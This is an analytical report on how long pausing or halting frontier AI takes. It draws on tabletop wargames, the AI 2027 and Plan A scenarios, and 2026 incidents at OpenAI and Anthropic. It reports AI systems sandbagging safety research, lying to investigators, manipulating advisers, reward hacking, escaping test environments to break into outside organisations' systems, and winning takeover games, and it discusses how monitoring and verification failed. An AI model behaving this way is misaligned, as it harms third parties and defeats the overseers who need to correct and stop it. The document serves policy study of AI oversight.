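The designers also let organisers change the game's timing. In the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* listed by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, the story starts in January 2028 and each turn covers one to three months. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. So, as in the other games, the facilitator decides how quickly a shutdown order takes effect.

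### What the group reports about outcomes

About 25 exercises informed *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project has since put the total at over 30. The project reports, in general terms, that most runs end with someone building superintelligence. In some, governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company ends up with the power. Cyberattacks happen in every run, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a world war in a few.

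This is weak evidence that players seldom manage a lasting halt. "Most" could mean anywhere from 16 to 29 of 30 games, and the runs without superintelligence may have ended in a pause, in a war or when the four hours ran out. The group doesn't report how many times players attempted a pause or how many rounds they needed to agree on one.

### Two games with opposite results

Someone who played in two of the exercises has compared them. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players expected the real government to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

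In the second game, "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent government, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. Everyone else behaved as the players expected them to in reality. China sought a pause and failed to get one, and the AIs won easily.

The player attributes the difference to bargaining power, especially what each side could expect if the talks failed. The United States had more computing power and international influence. Without a deal, it would probably win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China would probably lose, so in the first game it was happy with almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal but couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to back it, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, when China made the proposal,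 it had nothing to offer a leader in the race that didn't care about takeover risk.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the American government expects 90% of the benefits of advanced AI if it wins the race and keeps control of its systems. Racing is then worth 45% of the benefits if it puts the chance of losing control at 50%, and 81% if it puts that chance at 10%. Now suppose a pause would remove the danger, but China would insist on at least 30% of the benefits. The pause would be worth at most 70% to the United States, so a government worried about losing control would accept it and a more confident one would refuse.

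That calculation doesn't depend on how long the talks last. Extra months would help only if, in that time, the confident government raised its estimate of the danger from 10% to above 22%, or China caught up enough to reduce what the Americans expected to win.

Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. He agreed its position was rough but wanted to replay the game with China pressing for a deal early. The second game can't show whether that would have worked. Pressing early and forcefully might have won China some allies, but the player said the main obstacle was an American government that saw little to fear, and more pressure from Beijing might not have changed that.

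The scenario in the first game told the American players to want a pause, so the game isn't evidence that Washington could agree to one quickly. The players skipped the argument between agencies, companies and the White House that takes up most of RAND's sessions. The game instead tested whether a determined America could persuade the rest of the world to join it. The comparison also rests on one run of each version, with the AI's goals drawn at random.

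The second game did produce obstacles to a halt that the other exercises rarely mention. The AIs became very good at persuasion before they were generally superhuman, and past a certain point everyone who mattered needed AI advisers to keep up. The AIs used any conflict between humans to advance their own goals. An official considering a shutdown would therefore have been taking advice from an AI with a stake in the decision. The player was unsure whether real AIs will be that persuasive.

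The laboratories also failed to verify whether the AI was dangerous. It sought power but kept to some ethical limits, and they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which it would not have engaged in. The tests therefore found nothing, so a plan to halt only after a failed test would never have led to a halt.

At one point missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. That was a halt by force, but it also made new chips more valuable, so Taiwan, which makes most of them, mattered even more than before. If factories add 5 units a month to a stock of 100 (invented figures), a month's production is 5% of the stock. After strikes destroy 80 units, the same production is a quarter of what remains. The factories would replace the lost units in 16 months, so the strikes would delay AI development without ending it unless someone also stopped the factories.

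### Nine months on the clock

The designers started the second game about nine months before superintelligence. That choice ruled out any treaty that took a year to negotiate, however well the players bargained, because the game would have ended first.

The standard version starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms its best programmers and China has stolen a copy. Superintelligence arrives that December in *AI 2027*, so players have about eight months before it if the exercise keeps the same pace. The group starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that is "anywhere close to a robust prediction". It also thinks a major government intervention is unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer.

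That second reason excludes the most hopeful case for a halt, in which governments begin talking years ahead. It may be right, but the order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 shows that governments sometimes step in earlier. The group might reasonably not consider that suspension major, since it lasted less than three weeks.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the progress they describe over 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. The table shows how that range changes the time left at three points.

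| Starting point | Months left at the story's pace | Five times faster | Five times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard exercise, April 2027 | 8 | 1.6 | 40 |
| "Optimal China" game | 9 | 1.8 | 45 |
| Committee vote in *AI 2027*, October 2027 | 2 | 0.4 | 10 |

A year of talks fails if nine months are left, but would finish with nearly three years to spare if 45 months are left. The group's uncertainty about pace is therefore large enough to reverse the result of the second game, to the extent that lack of time caused it.

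The group has moved its forecasts later since April 2025, and in *AI 2040* superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. A later date doesn't help in the same way if the superhuman programmer also arrives later, because the gap between that programmer and superintelligence may be just as short. Governments gain time only if they start before the programmer exists, when they have less evidence that anything is wrong. The Optimal China players might have done no better with a two-year start, because an American government that ignored the danger nine months out would probably have ignored it twenty-four months out.

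### From the memo to the vote

*AI 2027* follows a decision about whether to halt an AI system from start to finish and dates it by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has built a model called Agent-4 that does its AI research. In September 2027 an older model detects that Agent-4 performs better on some safety research when researchers add noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal state also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover more than it should. The safety researchers write a memo asking the company to stop using Agent-4 until they understand what is happening. The leadership hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind.

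In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The researchers present their case to the committee, others say the evidence is inconclusive, and it votes.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has two endings from this point. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 against in the slowdown ending. It has the same evidence and takes the same time in both, and the outcome changes because two members vote differently.

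The story dates the memo and the vote only by month, so the interval between them could be anything from a few days to two months. It includes most of the steps from the first section: a warning, an attempt at verification, an argument about a rival and a political decision. The leak speeds things up a great deal, because it moves the decision out of the company and public anger gives politicians a reason to act. Without the leak, the safety team might still have been arguing with its leadership in December.

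The vote doesn't stop Agent-4 either. In the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, the company first cuts the shared memory through which the copies communicate. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down only after this, apparently before the end of October. By September Agent-4 is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a month's delay before a halt allows about four years of such progress, unless the method reaches its limits sooner.

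A month later the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to effectively shut down the most advanced AI projects at five trailing American companies. The companies' leaders agree in return for concessions, including a place in the combined project. It would be remarkably fast for a government to negotiate with five companies, take over most of their computing power and merge the leadership in a month.

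Talks with China go much worse. In August, before anyone has caught Agent-4, Chinese overtures to American diplomats lead nowhere. In the race ending, China offers unprecedented concessions in November in exchange for a pause treaty, but the President refuses because America is winning. In the slowdown ending, the two sides are level in ability by December, China is considering war, and diplomats debate options that include a full pause and an international regulator. They agree on nothing that month, because neither side wants to appear to give in and neither trusts the technology for detecting cheating. America then tightens its controls on chip exports.

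Both endings resemble the game in which China failed, which is unsurprising because the same group built all three. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending as the course they found most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending to find the likeliest way for humans to stay in control, but they do not recommend it as a plan. They say that wargames informed the scenario, but not which events came from a game, so nobody outside the group can tell whether the October vote came from players or from one writer's judgment. The dates are good evidence of what experienced forecasters consider possible, but they can't show that a real committee would act as quickly as the one in the scenario, or real diplomats as slowly.

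### Plan A and the time a deal needs

*AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the group's thinking as an admission that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to get ready.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the deal. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote it, also contributed some of the scenario's text, so his account is sympathetic. In the scenario, an American president proposes joint regulation to China in the late 2020s, and China agrees because it shares some of the same fears and is losing the AI race. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the countries could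 find 98.5% of the chips. In the early 2030s both countries speed up AI development together under a shared limit on how capable their AIs may be. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human minds and use those systems to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

Two kinds of duration appear in this account, and it is easy to confuse them. The first is how long the deal has to last. Alexander says the two countries should get what they want from it within a decade or two, and gives several reasons:

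- Agreements break down. The START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely made it to two years.
- Each side has to assume that the other has hidden the missing 1.5% of its chips and is using them to build a dangerous military AI. The group calculates that this would take somewhat more than a decade to pay off.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually people could train a dangerous AI on equipment that a university owns, and inspections of large data centres would no longer catch it.
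- The world also faces nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help to prevent.

All of these limit how long a slowdown can last, but they don't show how long it would take to agree on one.

The second kind of duration is preparation. According to Alexander, the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to have ready, which is longer than the whole Optimal China game. If work had started on the game's first day, it would have finished three months after superintelligence at the earliest. A Plan A type of deal would therefore not have been possible even if Beijing and Washington had agreed on everything immediately.

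A cruder deal could start sooner. *AI 2027* lists ways to check compliance, the easiest of which is for both countries to switch their AI chips off and let inspectors confirm it. That requires no new monitoring devices inside the chips, but it is extremely disruptive because everything that runs on them stops. A complete stop is therefore easier to verify than a slowdown, and a government in a hurry might have to choose a stop because it is the only option it can check.

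The same list suggests why a few hidden chips needn't block a short halt. The AI Futures Project assumes that a secret cluster with 5% of the earlier computing power could do research at roughly 5% of the speed. Work that takes nine months at full speed would take 15 years. Negotiators who want a six-month pause could therefore accept much looser inspections than those who want a ten-year one, and could presumably agree on terms faster.

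America's role in Plan A is again assigned. Alexander says that the country is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. Plan A is a written version of the first of the two games, and it also leaves out America's decision to make the offer. The group put a great deal of effort into whether China would sign and how to catch it cheating, but the story's premise is the only guide to how long Washington would take to decide.

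### The case for writing it all down

Kokotajlo calls the group's method "scenario scrutiny", a term he discussed on a podcast from Lawfare, a law and national security publication. The method is to test a policy by writing out, step by step, what would happen if someone adopted it. A proposal such as "the US should negotiate a pause with China" leaves out most of the difficulties. A writer who has to describe what happens the following March must say who inspects which buildings, what happens to chips already in use, and what China does if it suspects cheating. The AI Futures Project says its whole point was to work things out this way instead of relying on abstractions such as doom or utopia.

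Writing a detailed scenario shows that a verified slowdown depends on equipment that somebody has to start building a year or two earlier, which an hour of role-play would probably miss. It also produces dates that people can dispute. But every step that has to go right makes a plan less likely to succeed. Ten independent steps that each have an 80% chance of success all succeed only about 11% of the time. So a detailed scenario can be the best available description of a plan and still be a poor forecast of when it would be finished.

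Some of the criticism concerns pace. One reader of Astral Codex Ten wished that the group had thought more about a world in which AI's ability to improve itself stalls or slows. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research but says that people understand much less about how far this would speed up the growth of AI's abilities. That speed-up determines whether the gap between the superhuman programmer and superintelligence is nine months or four years. If it is four years, there is less reason to treat every month of talks as an emergency, but no less reason to hold them.

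Friedman finds Plan A's politics less convincing than its engineering. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, he argues that the plan avoids the hardest part of the bargain by giving China most of what it would want: access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the front. Those are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse, while a deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. In terms of the invented example above, he doubts that any split would meet both sides' minimums. If he is right, negotiations could take years even if neither side is slow.

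A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as the safety community does, as a race with China towards superintelligence. The reader argues that politicians mostly don't think in those terms now, and that a government that came to do so would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands. A takeover would also change the timetable, since the government could then stop the laboratories without negotiating with their executives.

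In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reject the common argument that a slowdown is unworkable because America couldn't check whether China was slowing down too. As their title suggests, they think the delay lies mainly with politicians. The December talks in *AI 2027* also fail mainly because of political leaders, who don't make a deal even though engineers on both sides think they could enforce one.

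## How long real AI pauses took in 2026

The memo and the vote in *AI 2027* are fictional, but OpenAI and Anthropic did halt parts of their work in 2026 and published some of the dates. Those dates show how long some steps actually took, whereas in the exercises a designer or facilitator decides their length. OpenAI gives the time of one security alert to the minute but not the day a two-week training pause began. The table lists the day a halt began separately from the day the public heard about it, because in one case they were more than four months apart.

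| What stopped | Harmful event | Company noticed | Halt began | Public announcement | Resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking evaluation | 11–13 July | 19 July | 19 July | 21 July | Unknown |
| OpenAI's training of its latest models for release | 11–13 July | 19 July | Unknown | 18 August | Two weeks later, day unknown |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | 11–13 July | 19 July | Unknown | 18 August | 28 August |
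| OpenAI's most capable models (training and internal use) | 20 September | Unknown | 20 September | By 25 September | 1 October |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations | From April | 23 July | 23 July | 30 July | By 31 August |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | From April | 23 July | Unknown | 31 August | Mostly by 31 August |
| Anthropic's changes to its training environments | No single event | Spring | April | 31 August | About a month later |
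| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers | Unknown | Unknown | 12 June | 12 June | 1 July |
| Unknown (Australian Medicare portal) | 18 June | August | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when its agents got out of the test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. In its incident report, OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face production machine to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about suspicious activity inside its own network at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. The halt therefore began about five and a half hours after the alert, but more than eight days after the first confirmed leak.

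| Trigger | Time until staff began stopping the evaluation |
|---|---|
| First alert, 27 June | 22 days |
| Agents reach the internet, 8 July | Nearly 12 days |
| First leak from Hugging Face, 11 July | 8.5 days |
| Alert on 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |

On 27 June, responders correctly linked odd network activity to the hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Ministers in RAND's FlowGPT exercise had a similar difficulty because they had not agreed when a series of incidents became a crisis.

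A two-day pause came a week later, after the agents' activity knocked out a shared software server on 4 July. Responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were back on the internet by another route. According to OpenAI, when testing resumed, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were passing messages to one another. Responders had noticed those messages on 27 June.

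OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An earlier alert helps only if the people who receive it act, and the responders on 27 June didn't. OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August addresses that problem more directly, because responders must treat doubt as a reason to pause. The responders on 27 June had found the agents responsible, so they could hardly have called the alert false.

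Completing the halt took much longer than starting it. OpenAI blocked new launches of the evaluation by 20 July and said it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July. It stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, then found one more saved version and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI therefore took ten days from the alert to shut down the last known version, even though it controlled the models and wanted them off. It is now building a tool to find and halt evaluations throughout the company. A government searching for escaped copies on other people's computers would probably need longer.

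### Whose agent was it?

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. It knew an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them during its investigation.

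So attribution came one day after OpenAI's alert and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. It went quickly once the two companies compared evidence, because each held part of it. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July.

Neither company needed to know who was responsible before stopping the activity. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation the day before it linked it to the attack. This supports the view of players in RAND's *Robot Insurgency* that officials can isolate compromised systems before they know who is to blame. But those players wanted attribution mainly to choose between war and cooperation, a choice neither company faced. OpenAI was also willing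 to admit responsibility within a day, whereas a government whose agent had escaped might deny it for as long as it could.

### Stopping before the answer was in

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. If so, the pause began between 20 July and 4 August, two to four weeks before the public heard about it.

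OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and was still holding back some smaller runs on 1 September. If the hold on the largest run began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days. That figure reflects how long OpenAI took to meet its new security requirements, and doesn't show whether the decision to hold the run took ten minutes or a week.

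OpenAI's handling of Astra shows a decision under uncertainty more clearly. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might have reached its Critical level of cybersecurity capability. It slowed the release and voluntarily told the US administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed on 1 September, 25 days later, that Astra had reached that level. Had OpenAI waited for confirmation before tightening its controls, work on Astra could have continued under the old rules for those 25 days. By acting before confirmation, the company took verification off the critical path in the first section's timetable.

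No team in Intelligence Rising agreed to wait when the facilitator offered it a last chance to do so before it deployed RTAI. OpenAI delayed a flagship model, Astra, but it expected to release the model within weeks and had little reason to think it would lose the whole race by waiting.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic reviewed its evaluations in response to OpenAI's disclosure. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began going through its records on Thursday 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified, among 141,006 test runs, three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It notified its evaluation partner and the organisations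 on Monday and published an account on Thursday 30 July.

The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic noticed them 84 to 113 days later, depending on the exact date in April, and publication followed after another seven days, so more than 90% of the total time passed before Anthropic noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't detected anything themselves, so without the review the incidents might have stayed hidden much longer.

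Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI published, so when one company is slow to tell the public about a problem, another can take longer to notice its own. If OpenAI had published an account of the server compromise on 6 July, Anthropic might have started two weeks earlier, although a less dramatic story might not have prompted a search.

Anthropic disclosed some of its halts months later. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company said in a post of 31 August that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, for several weeks. Reuters reported that external cyber evaluations had also been on hold for "several weeks", while internal ones stopped only briefly. The same post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), also disclosed that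 in February Anthropic had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model started finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were producing new ones faster than they could check them.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged problems such as broken tasks in more than 10% of the environments in use. It also admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could fail in the same way.

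### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models, and had announced the wider pause by 25 September. It resumed on 1 October, which it described as 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so the pause began on the day of the incident.

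That is much faster than in July. Better monitoring may explain some of the difference, and so may the staff's experience with a similar emergency two months before. The September incident was also smaller, so the two cases aren't a fair test of whether OpenAI's new procedures work.

OpenAI did much of its checking after it had stopped. It set teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. Any lengthy search delayed the restart and left the models idle, whereas the players in RAND's exercises spent their time on verification while the danger continued. Stopping before checking only works if the halt does little enough harm to be started on weak evidence. Eleven days without training is expensive for a developer, but disconnecting a country's power stations for eleven days to look for agents would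 do enormous harm.

On 23 October, 22 days after training resumed, OpenAI first disclosed the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

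### Two cases with missing dates

People outside the company may wait longest to hear about an incident. The breach of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Depending on the day in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to notice the breach and another 10 to 40 days to report it. Noticing took longer in every case, but even ten days would be a long wait for an official responsible for health records. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, so there may be other cases like this one.

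The known dates for the government-ordered suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 begin with the order, issued at 5:21pm on 12 June. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models late that evening, so it carried out the order in less than seven hours. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, says the order reportedly came after Amazon gave the administration a report on a way round the models' safeguards. The date of that report is unknown. Cyber Security News (2026) adds that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns, so at least one company and one agency had looked at the problem before the Commerce Department acted.

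Lifting the controls took 18 days. According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests. These talks are the closest any of the 2026 cases came to a negotiation, and they were between a company and its own government about restarting a product the company wanted to sell.

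### The longest step

| Case | Noticing | Tracing the cause | Deciding to stop | Telling others | Longest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 8 days | 1 day | 5.5 hours | Same day to Hugging Face, next day to the public | Noticing |
| OpenAI, September | Unknown | Unknown | Same day | Up to 5 days | Telling others |
| Anthropic's evaluations | 12 to 16 weeks | 1 day | Same day | 3 days to the organisations, 6 to the public | Noticing |
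| Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | Unknown | Unknown | 10 to 40 days | Noticing |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Same day | Unknown |

Noticing was the longest step in all three cases where its length is known. If the Hugging Face case is instead counted from the alert of 27 June, deciding becomes its longest step, at 22 days, because the staff looked at the evidence and chose to continue.

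In the real cases, most of the delay came before anyone in charge knew there was a decision to make. RAND's games leave out this period because players learn about the crisis in the opening briefing. Planted alerts would measure this delay, and a policy game could include it by hiding the first signs among routine reports.

The short decision times need some caution because OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly stopping tests and training, which bring in no immediate revenue, and their own managers could give the order. The government ordered the only halt that took a released product away from customers. The table also includes only incidents that somebody noticed. If others remain undiscovered, the typical time to notice is longer than these figures suggest.

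### No rival to ask

Each company in these cases decided alone. OpenAI didn't ask Anthropic or any Chinese laboratory to stop as well, and no treaty governed the length of a pause. The cases are therefore evidence about noticing, verification and carrying out a halt, but not about getting a rival to stop and keep its word, which is where most players in Intelligence Rising failed.

Anthropic similarly distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field, and says the latter would need coordination between government and industry that outsiders can verify. In February it rolled back its commitment to pause training of models it couldn't control, Axios reported. Its summer pauses were narrow enough for it to manage alone.

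Rivals would also have found it difficult to verify a halt in these cases. For 22 days, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have wrongly believed that its training was still paused. In an agreement between competitors, a discrepancy like that would look like cheating even if nobody had intended to deceive.

Governments have taken longer to consult each other. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, 66 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. OpenAI's September pause began five days before the announcement and ended six days after it, so a company could start and finish a pause of that length while the two governments were still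 arranging to talk. The channel could make the first phone call quicker in the next crisis, but each government would still have to decide what it wanted from the other before they could agree to a halt.

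## Whether a game can measure how long a decision takes

OpenAI's published timestamps show how long the company took to begin its July halt. An exercise has only turns, which have to be converted into time.

### Turning minutes into months

Suppose that a round lasts thirty minutes and represents three months, much as in the AI Futures Project's exercises. Ten minutes of argument about shutting down a model then takes up thirty days of game time, although the players had only one short conversation. A real committee might have the same conversation in the same ten minutes and then wait a month for test results.

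The converted figure also depends on the game. Ten minutes of play represents about 28 hours in a RAND session, where an hour covers roughly a week, and about eight months in Intelligence Rising.

A designer could try to take the ratio of elapsed time to discussion time from a real crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) puts the recorded meetings of ExComm, President Kennedy's advisory group during the Cuban Missile Crisis, at 43 hours. The crisis lasted thirteen days by the usual count, so the advisers spent at most about one hour in seven of it in recorded discussion. A ratio of seven to one might suit a similar crisis, but it would be badly wrong for a dispute between a government and a company over a popular model, in which the two sides might meet for two hours in total over three weeks, a ratio of about 250 to 1.

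Turns also limit how precisely a game can date a decision. If each turn covers a week and a team orders a halt in the third turn, the order could fall anywhere between day 14 and day 21. If the trigger also came at an unknown point in the first turn, the time to halt could be anything from 7 to 21 days. If a hotline saved two days, the order would still fall in the same turn five times out of seven, assuming that orders are spread evenly over the week.

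Shorter turns make it possible to date a decision more precisely. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame in which five turns stood for roughly 24 hours of a crisis in the Arctic, so a decision could be dated to within about five hours. But the facilitator decides when a turn ends, so a team that would have argued all night in a real crisis still has to hand in its answer.

The length of a turn may influence what players decide. In July 1995, 25 people gathered at a research institute in Austria to play the cabinets of the United States, the European Union, Russia and China in a game about climate policy. The first day was set in 2005 and the second in 2020. Parson (1996), in *A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise*, noticed that the teams seemed to plan about fifteen years ahead, the same as the gap between the two days. He adds that such lead times are fairly typical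 of environmental negotiations, so the gap may not have influenced the teams. Still, players who are told that the next turn is three months away may conclude that a treaty takes three months.

### How little four games can rule out

Jeremy Sepinsky, a game designer at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, told Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game?* that a team that wins a wargame has found one potential way to succeed among an infinite number. Similarly, a game in which players agree to halt an AI system in two turns shows that such a sequence of events is coherent, but it takes many games to learn how common it is.

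In an invented example, none of four sessions ends with an order to halt. If the true chance of a halt in any session is *p*, the chance of four sessions without one is (1 − *p*)⁴, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 53%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, four sessions without a halt can't rule out that slightly more than half of such groups would order one.

| Independent games in which something never happened | Highest true rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
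|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 43 | 7% |

These numbers match RAND's Robot Insurgency sessions, the Intelligence Rising games with a completed form, and all the Intelligence Rising games in the facilitators' study. The last row matters most because the facilitators offered a final chance to wait in almost every game and no team took it. Taken at face value, this result implies that fewer than about 7% of such teams would wait.

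That holds only if the games were independent, like separate coin tosses, and they weren't. Three people ran all 43, with 20, 19 and 15 games each, counting shared sessions twice. If one of them tended to offer the last chance in a discouraging tone, a third of the games would be skewed in the same direction. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also recruited players by word of mouth, which brought in groups of people who already talked to one another about AI risk.

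Statisticians allow for this by converting the clustered games into an equivalent number of independent ones. They divide the number of games by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of games per facilitator and *r* measures how alike one facilitator's games are, from 0 (no more alike than games run by different facilitators) to 1 (identical). With about 14 games each and an invented *r* of 0.2, the 43 games count as roughly 12 independent ones, and the limit rises from 7% to about 22%. If each facilitator's games always came out the same way, there would be only three independent results and the limit would be 63%. Nobody has estimated *r* for these games, and it would be hard to estimate with only three facilitators.

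Estimating how long a decision takes requires even more games. If RAND had timed its four Robot Insurgency sessions, the true median (the time by which half of all such groups would have finished) would probably have fallen between the fastest and slowest times, but there would have been a one-in-eight chance that all four times fell on the same side of it.

### Which way the errors point

More games wouldn't remove a bias that affects all of them. The features of a typical exercise push its timing in both directions:

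| Feature of the exercise | Likely effect on the time players take |
|---|---|
| Everyone needed is in one room | Too short |
| Staff have already written the options | Too short |
| The round ends on schedule | Too short |
| Nobody loses money, office or lives | Probably too short |
| Players are new to the job they are playing | Too long |
| Players have no lawyers, engineers or translators to ask | Too long |
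| Players argue about whether the story is plausible | Too long |

Parson's game provides some evidence for the second half of the table. The organisers sent out the scenarios only a week ahead, and most players seemed to know only their own team's material. Teams spent much of their time deciding whom to see in what order and walking between meetings. The students assigned to help each team had two days of training on the computer model and very little on anything else, so they often couldn't help when a team stalled. Timing those talks would have included delays that real diplomats avoid because foreign ministries have staff to arrange meetings, and it would have missed the delays that real diplomats face.

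*Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) describes a mistake that makes games run too fast, the "sanitary fantasy", in which the designer assumes that nothing will go wrong and nobody will misbehave. Real weapons fail, contractors miss deadlines, and colleagues put their own interests ahead of the organisation's. Designers find it hard to include such things because they reflect badly on the people designing and playing the game. In an exercise about halting AI, the equivalents would be an official who withholds a warning because it embarrasses her department, or a shutdown command that fails. Both would add time, and a government that sponsors an exercise about itself has little wish to see either.

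The effect of stakes is the least certain. A real minister who could be blamed for a costly and unnecessary shutdown would probably hesitate longer than a player, but one who was watching people die might hesitate less.

Without measurements, no one can work out the combined effect. If the shared room and ready-made options cut the time to a third and inexperience doubles it, the game takes two thirds as long as the real decision. If inexperience quadruples it instead, the game takes a third longer than the real decision. These figures are invented, but both cases are plausible. An organiser could at least measure the effect of inexperience by timing serving officials and students on the same scenario.

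### What game designers say games are for

Most designers of these exercises don't claim to measure how long a decision takes. Rubel (2019), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, treats knowledge from a game as valid if it has "sufficient practical correspondence to our environment to be useful for problem solving". By that standard, an exercise can be valid for some questions and not others, so RAND's Cabinet sessions may be valid evidence of why ministers hesitate but not of how long they hesitate.

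The game designer Ellie Bartels sorts policy games into four types, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise:

- System exploration games draw out how experts think a problem works.
- Alternative conditions games change the circumstances and compare what players decide.
- Innovation games look for new options.
- Evaluation games judge players' actions against a standard.

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, distinguish these types by whether the aim is to understand a problem or to address it, and by whether the research is at an early or a mature stage. RAND's sessions are mainly system exploration. To find out whether a hotline shortens a halt, an organiser would need an alternative conditions game, played with and without the hotline, but almost all published AI exercises have only one condition.

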